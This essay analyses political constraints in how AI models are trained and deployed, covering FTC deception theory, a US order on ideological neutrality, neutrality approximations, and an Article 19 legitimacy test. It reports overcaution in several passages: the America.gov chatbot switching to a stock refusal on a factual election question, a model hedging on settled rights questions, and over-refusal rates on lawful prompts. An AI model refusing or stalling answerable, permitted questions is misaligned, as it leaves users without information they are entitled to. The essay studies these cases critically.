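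The Commission's best reply is that it would be enforcing a company's promise rather than requiring political balance. A company could build a model for conservatives, for progressives or for supporters of C, as long as it said so. The FTC has separated advertising from content before. In a 1967 case, it acted against advertisements promising that readers of a health encyclopedia could prevent most diseases, but it did not challenge the books themselves. Even the three groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company describes its product one way and secretly designs it another.

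This reply is strong when the promise is specific. Suppose a developer advertises that it never tells annotators which side to favour in a territorial dispute, but its guideline contains the clause about T. The FTC could prove the deception by comparing the advertisement with the guideline, without deciding who owns T or reading any of the model's answers. This also partly answers an objection from Purnell and Thierer, who expect enforcement to mean officials checking each model's outputs against its stated ideology.

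The proposal relies heavily on an implied promise to give the best answer, and the reply is much weaker when applied to that promise. To enforce it, the FTC would have to decide what the best answer was, and a question about values may not have one. Szóka and colleagues quote a footnote in which the FTC admits that the line "may be difficult to draw" and offers one clear case, a model that must put "a singular ideological objective over all else". The clause about T is one rule among thousands in a guideline, so it might not meet that description.

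The disclosure remedy also raises a free-speech problem. Courts generally let the government require businesses to state "purely factual and uncontroversial information", but a company's announcement that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy would be controversial. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think that a duty to publish facts such as training sources or existing system prompts would be more likely to survive in court. Publishing a system prompt wouldn't reveal the clause about T, because that clause works through the annotators' labels. The company would have to publish the relevant part of the guideline, which is also an existing text.

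### Agency power and pressure on developers

A policy statement tells companies how an agency reads existing law. Even in final form, it can't create new legal duties. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point to the Federal Communications Commission, which adopted a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the agency's order against Comcast in 2010 because the agency lacked the authority to issue it. The groups also argue that Congress would have to clearly authorize the FTC to set a national standard of accuracy for AI, and that an executive order can't give it that authority.

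But a weak legal document can still change what companies do. An investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court, and a vague standard gives cautious developers a reason to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes. The three groups call this jawboning, which means using official statements to push private parties to do what the government couldn't lawfully order. A developer under that pressure might quietly revise its annotation guideline, and its motive would be as hard for outsiders to prove as Apple's.

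The groups expect unequal enforcement. They contrast xAI, which won a $200 million defence contract shortly after Grok's antisemitic answers, with Anthropic, which Trump called a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to stop using its products. The contrast is a reason for suspicion, but the dispute with Anthropic was also about its terms for military use, and the FTC has not named a target for its theory. A future administration could use the same theory against models it considered wrong about climate change or vaccines.

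### Whether a neutrality rule is itself a political constraint

One answer is yes, because a vendor can only meet a neutrality requirement by deciding how its model treats politics. A developer that wants to pass the Energy Department's tests might tell annotators to rate answer B higher because it describes both claims to T. B then becomes a prescribed label, as A was under the original clause. If the developer trains one model for all its customers, the rule also affects people who have nothing to do with the government.

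The order's examples of dogma also come from the left. It warns against dogmas "such as DEI", according to Harper, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote a longer list that includes critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. A vendor reading that list would learn which answers are likely to cause trouble, and would have less reason to worry about answers that slant to the right. In a separate statement, EFF describes the order as an attempt to make companies' models conform to the administration's ideology.

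The opposite answer is that a rule against taking sides differs in kind from a rule that picks a side. The neutrality principle doesn't dictate a model's conclusion about T, and users can still ask for an argument for either country. The government is also a customer, and customers may specify what they buy. Even the three groups concede that the order "may well be permissible" for the government's own purchases, and they object mainly to extending it to everyone else. Vought's version leaves out the words "such as DEI" and would apply equally to a model that secretly favoured conservative positions.

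The first answer is right that a neutrality requirement is a deliberate rule about political answers, as are Anthropic's traits and OpenAI's defaults. Vendors will probably carry it out partly through training data, but being deliberate doesn't make the rule slanted. The wording of M-26-04 is even-handed and the order's examples are not, so the slant will depend on which outputs agencies treat as violations. If agencies published those decisions, outsiders could count how many went against left-leaning and right-leaning answers, but they would also need to know how often the models leaned each way to begin with.

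### The America.gov chatbot

America.gov, a chatbot that the US government launched on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information and services, shows how hard it is to judge neutrality from outside. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on its first day, the chatbot answered a question about widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election by saying that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome, contradicting Trump's false claim that he won. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

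The second answer is a refusal, which fits poorly with the truth-seeking principle because official records answer the question. Its neutrality is harder to judge. A rule against discussing any past election nominally treats the parties alike, but here it removed a correction of one politician's claim. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on inflation, rejecting his claim that it was the worst ever under President Biden.

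Nobody has established why the answer changed. The Straits Times reports that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The answer changed overnight, on one subject, to a stock sentence, which suggests a new system prompt or filter more than retraining. If so, the constraint was added in deployment, and the model's training data may contain no rule about elections. An operator might have added it to please the president, or to keep a service for passports and benefits out of politics after Democratic politicians had spread its answers online. Chatbots' answers also vary by chance, but that is less likely to explain such a specific refusal. The system prompts and filter settings from those two days would probably show what changed, but M-26-04 does not require anyone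 to publish them.

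## When a political constraint is a legitimate policy choice

A rule requiring balance is as deliberate as the clause about territory T, so being deliberate can't be what makes a political constraint wrong. A rule is legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it from whoever imposed it, even if they would have chosen a different one. Legitimacy is separate from bias, which depends on the reference standard. C's foreign ministry could openly run a model that argues C's case, which would be biased by the standard of even-handedness but wouldn't wrong anyone. A government could also secretly order every developer to give the correct date of a treaty, and people could reasonably object to the order without disputing the date.

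### Somebody has to choose

The broadest defence of political constraints is that no guideline is free of values. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and gives several reasons why no model can achieve it. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. A moderate position is still a position, and staying out of a dispute tends to help the stronger side. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know. Models also produce text partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

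Fisher and colleagues tested models against targets they had set in advance for each type of question. For example, a model was supposed to present several views on matters of political opinion but answer directly about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of the opinion questions and answered 64.6% of the rights questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of the rights questions, which Fisher and colleagues considered too cautious. Someone who thinks the scope of those rights is open to debate would call the same answers correct, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their targets are subjective.

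The argument shows that every guideline involves choices, but not that all choices are equally good. A developer may have to take some position on how to discuss who ought to have T, but that doesn't justify a false answer about who administers it. Although Fisher and colleagues consider full neutrality impossible, they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality is a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies them to the question "Who ought to have T?"

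| Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model describes T's landscape | The user may be confused, and the chosen facts may still favour one side |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak claims may look as good as strong ones |
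| Output transparency | The model favours C and labels the answer as one-sided | The answer can still sway the user |
| Uniform neutrality | Users in C and D get the same answer | That answer may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an answer that matches their own view | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's overall lean | The lean remains |
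| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leans | Users need real alternatives and must know how each one leans |

Some kinds of neutrality conflict. A model can't give everyone the same answer and also match each user's opinion, so a promise of "neutrality" means little unless the developer says which kind.

### Fair ways to choose

If somebody has to choose, people who disagree need a fair way of doing it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found it probably couldn't persuade everyone else, so building it in would mean imposing it on them. He looks instead for principles that people could accept as fair while keeping their own values, and considers three ways to find them:

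- **Human rights.** People in many cultures support these, for different reasons. They would count against a guideline that praised expelling D's people from T, but they don't settle who ought to have the territory.
- **A veil of ignorance.** In this thought experiment, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People who didn't know whether they lived in C or D would have little reason to accept the clause, and would probably prefer answer B, which describes both claims.
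- **Democratic choice.** People discuss the options and vote.

Voting has an advantage over the other two, since it shows that people have actually endorsed a rule, not merely that they could. But the result depends on who votes. Suppose C has 100 million voters, 90% of whom think T belongs to C, and D has 20 million, 10% of whom agree. In a joint vote, the clause would get 90 + 2 = 92 million of 120 million votes, or 77%. If each country had one vote, the result would be a tie. Gabriel asks whether such a vote should represent individuals or states, and doubts that a perfect system exists.

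In practice, few people affected by a guideline have any say in it. The Swiss developers who surveyed 163 residents about their charter did more than most developers to consult the public. Gabriel cites a comparison of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI. Companies and private industry had produced the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

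### Editorial freedom where a few companies dominate

A developer might reply that, like a newspaper choosing an editorial line, it doesn't need anyone's vote. American law partly supports this reply. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, as EFF recounts, the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging other people's speech as "expressive activity of its own". In a separate opinion, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Barrett wrote that if people decide to exclude a message and write an algorithm to carry out that decision, the First Amendment protects their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like.

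By that reasoning, because a person chose the clause about T, it would have a stronger claim to legal protection than a slant the model picked up from web text. It may therefore be easier to blame someone for a deliberate rule, but harder for a government to ban it.

xAI used the editorial argument against Colorado's original AI law. It called developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, and said the state would force it to change its training data and system prompts. The court paused enforcement without settling the argument, after a joint request from both sides that Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes.

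A right to publish a slanted model doesn't make the slant good policy. The comparison with newspapers also weakens if a few companies serve most users, because people who dislike one paper's politics can usually read another. Fisher and colleagues describe a diverse market as one in which models' answers to the same question vary by more than some threshold:

Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k

Here M₁(x) to Mₙ(x) are the answers of n models to question x, and k is the threshold. But this kind of variety doesn't guarantee that both sides are represented. If answers are scored from −1 (fully for D) to +1 (fully for C), three models that score 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 all favour C, yet their scores vary exactly as much as −0.4, 0 and 0.4, which include both sides. The formula also gives a model with a thousand users the same weight as one with a billion.

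A large developer's market power justifies expecting more openness from it, but is a poor reason to let a government write its guideline, since that would replace a few companies' choices with one state's. Whether American governments can compel even modest openness is still in dispute. California requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, and xAI is challenging that law too, partly on free-speech grounds (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). A judge refused to block the law, and on 18 November xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Even if the law stands, a summary of datasets would probably not reveal the clause about T.

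### Laws that travel with the model

Governments can instead defend a political constraint as regulation of a service in their territory, like their rules for banks, medicines and broadcasters. Gabriel sees the appeal of matching AI to the principles of justice of the society that uses it, provided people there really endorse them. But he rejects the idea that whoever governs a territory "acquires the right to determine how AI is used".

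A law has more authority if the people subject to it can vote out the lawmakers, criticise the law and challenge it in court. China's rules on subversion and the national image have especially little authority because they restrict the criticism people would need to get them changed. But democratic approval doesn't justify every restriction. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, Kaye (2018), then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, criticised vague Chinese bans on "false" information. He also included Germany's law on removing illegal posts, with its short deadlines and heavy penalties, among measures likely to undermine free expression even in democracies.

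The argument from territory is also limited because trained weights cross borders. If C requires developers to train the clause into their models, a student in Brazil who downloads one of those models gets a policy set by a parliament she can't vote for. The Oversight Board warns that applications built on these models could inadvertently spread some governments' restrictions on speech. If C wants to regulate only its own territory, it has a narrower option in a server filter limited to users there, though the filter wouldn't affect people in C who run open-weight models on their own computers.

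### Caution and silence

A developer can tell annotators to prefer cautious answers on contested subjects over answers that take a side. This is defensible because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, neutrality leaves people free to make their own decisions, and it is often hard to know which view is best. A company whose users include supporters of both C and D may reasonably think it should not tell either group who ought to have T.

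But silence can favour whichever country already controls T, and Fisher and colleagues add that refusals could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Caution is much easier to defend when the model withholds only its opinion and still explains the facts and the evidence for each claim.

Broad refusal isn't technically necessary. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each. The models from xAI, Google and Meta responded to more than 90% of them, and only Alibaba's Qwen responded to fewer than 73%.

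### The Article 19 test

International law has a test for restrictions on expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 170 states had ratified by 2018, protects the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. A model has no such right, but its users do. A state that restricts the right must meet three conditions, which the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains:

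- **Provided by law.** The rule must be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it can't give officials unlimited discretion.
- **For a listed aim.** The permitted aims are to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessary and proportionate.** The restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve its aim. The state has to show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat.

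Suppose C's parliament turns the clause about T into law after riots near the border. The law is public and clear, and preventing riots is a matter of public order. But the clause affects every answer about T, even to a child's geography question. A rule against helping users organise violence would protect public order with much less interference, so the clause fails the test of necessity.

The same test gives different results for different items on China's list of risks. Rules on privacy and defamation protect the rights and reputations of others, so they could pass if carefully written. "Harming the image of the state" is too vague to meet the first condition, and protecting a state's image isn't one of the aims the treaty lists. The Committee also says that punishing publishers solely for criticising the government or political system can never be necessary. China signed the treaty in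 1998 but hasn't ratified it, so critics can judge China's rules by this test but can't say China is fully bound by it.

### How far the test binds companies

The treaty binds states, not companies. According to the Committee, states must also protect people from private interference with expression, but only as far as the right can apply between private parties. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. These principles aren't legally binding, but Kaye argues that the largest internet companies should follow them because of their role in public life. He adds that companies that follow human rights standards are better placed to resist government demands for censorship.

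The Future of Free Speech adapted the test for AI companies by accepting a public, detailed policy in place of a law. It looked at eight companies' rules on hate speech and found that xAI had none. Of the other seven, only Mistral AI clearly defined whom its rule protected, and none explained which legitimate aim its restrictions served. These rules were for users, and companies disclose even less about how they instruct the people who rate answers.

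The full test would be too strict for a company. A developer that trains its model to give short political answers because users prefer them isn't pursuing any aim on the list, but it isn't violating anyone's rights either. The Future of Free Speech acknowledges that it is unclear how the standards apply to private conversations with a chatbot. The reasons behind the test apply to companies more easily than its exact terms do. People should be able to find out what the rule is, learn its purpose and object to it.

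### Six questions to ask about a rule

These arguments suggest six questions about any political constraint:

1. Is the rule disclosed? People can't judge or challenge a rule they don't know about.
2. Who authorised it? An elected parliament, a party leadership and a contractor's manager have different kinds of authority.
3. Can people contest it? *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) ties the legitimacy of principles for AI to people's right to speak about them and influence them.
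4. Does it require the model to say anything false?
5. Does it treat like cases alike? A rule about C's claim should also apply to D's, unless the claims differ in a way that matters.
6. Can users go elsewhere? A rule in one of many products restricts people less than a rule that covers them all.

The table applies them to five rules. The Chinese rule is the ban on content that harms the state's image, and the balance rule is the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The last column assumes that a democracy has passed a law against Holocaust denial and that developers apply it in training.

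| Question | Chinese annotation rule | Apple's sensitive-topic list | xAI's instructions | Published balance rule | Ban on Holocaust denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed? | The standard is public, but companies' detailed guidelines are not | No, the press obtained it | No, though Musk has publicly stated his aims | Yes, though more detailed rules may be private | Yes |
| Authorised by whom? | An unelected government | The company | The company | The company | An elected parliament |
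| Open to challenge? | Users can complain about a service, but criticising the rule is risky | No known procedure | No known procedure | Critics can quote the text, but the company decides | Yes, in courts and elections |
| Requires falsehood? | Not expressly, but it can exclude true answers | None reported | None reported | No, if accuracy takes priority over balance | No |
| Like cases alike? | No, it protects one state's image | Partly: it covers many disputes, but gives Apple's own reputation a special category | No, it looks for "woke" faults only | That is its aim, but someone decides which questions have two sides | Disputed if the law ignores other genocides |
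| Users can go elsewhere? | Not easily in mainland China, where the same duties apply to every public service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not easily within the country |

One serious fault can outweigh several minor virtues, so it would be a mistake to add up the favourable answers. China's rule is better disclosed than Apple's or xAI's but harder to defend, because it suppresses accurate criticism and leaves people in China few alternatives. Apple could answer much of the criticism by publishing its list and explaining why the list includes its own reputation. xAI would also have to justify its one-sided search. The balance rule does well, though users have no say in which disputes deserve balance.

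The ban on Holocaust denial is the hardest case. It protects a true answer, but the UN Human Rights Committee says the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights doesn't permit general bans on mistaken opinions about past events. The treaty may allow a narrower law if it protects people's rights or targets hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, which Article 20 requires states to prohibit. In 1996, the Committee found that France hadn't violated the treaty by convicting Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to murder Jews.

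Training a model is different from punishing a person. A developer has good reason to stop its model from presenting Holocaust denial as fact, whether or not the law requires it, because the denial is false. The rule would be hard to defend if it also made annotators reject answers that explain what deniers claim and how historians know they are wrong, because students and teachers need those answers.

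### A disclosed falsehood and a secret correction

Suppose C's elected parliament requires every chatbot to say that C administers T, although D has done so for forty years. The law is public, courts can review it, and each answer has a notice below it that the wording follows C's law. Under the FTC's disclosure theory, a prominent enough notice would probably prevent a charge of deception. But users wouldn't learn from the notice who actually administers T. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced the political decisions even of people who knew about the bias. The notice could also disappear when another company builds the same weights into its own product.

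This rule isn't legitimate for a general assistant, because who runs T is a question of fact that a parliament can't settle by setting C's policy. The same sentence would be harmless in a tool for writing novels in which C won the war, since nobody would take it as fact.

Suppose that most annotators wrongly believe an old treaty gave T to C, and a developer secretly tells them to reject answers that repeat the mistake. The model becomes more accurate. The developer may also have a decent reason for secrecy, such as protecting its annotators from harassment by C's supporters. It would be wrong to condemn the instruction simply because it is secret and political, since withdrawing it would bring the error back.

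Even so, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If a developer has 20 such rules, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The usual checks on annotators would not catch the bad rule, because annotators who followed it would all agree with one another. Historians outside the company might spot the error immediately if they could read the rule. A developer with good evidence for a correction can usually publish the rule and the evidence without naming any annotators, or at least show both to an independent auditor. A government has less room for secrecy, because under Article 19 a secret restriction on what people may say or read fails the first condition, even if every statement it protects is true.
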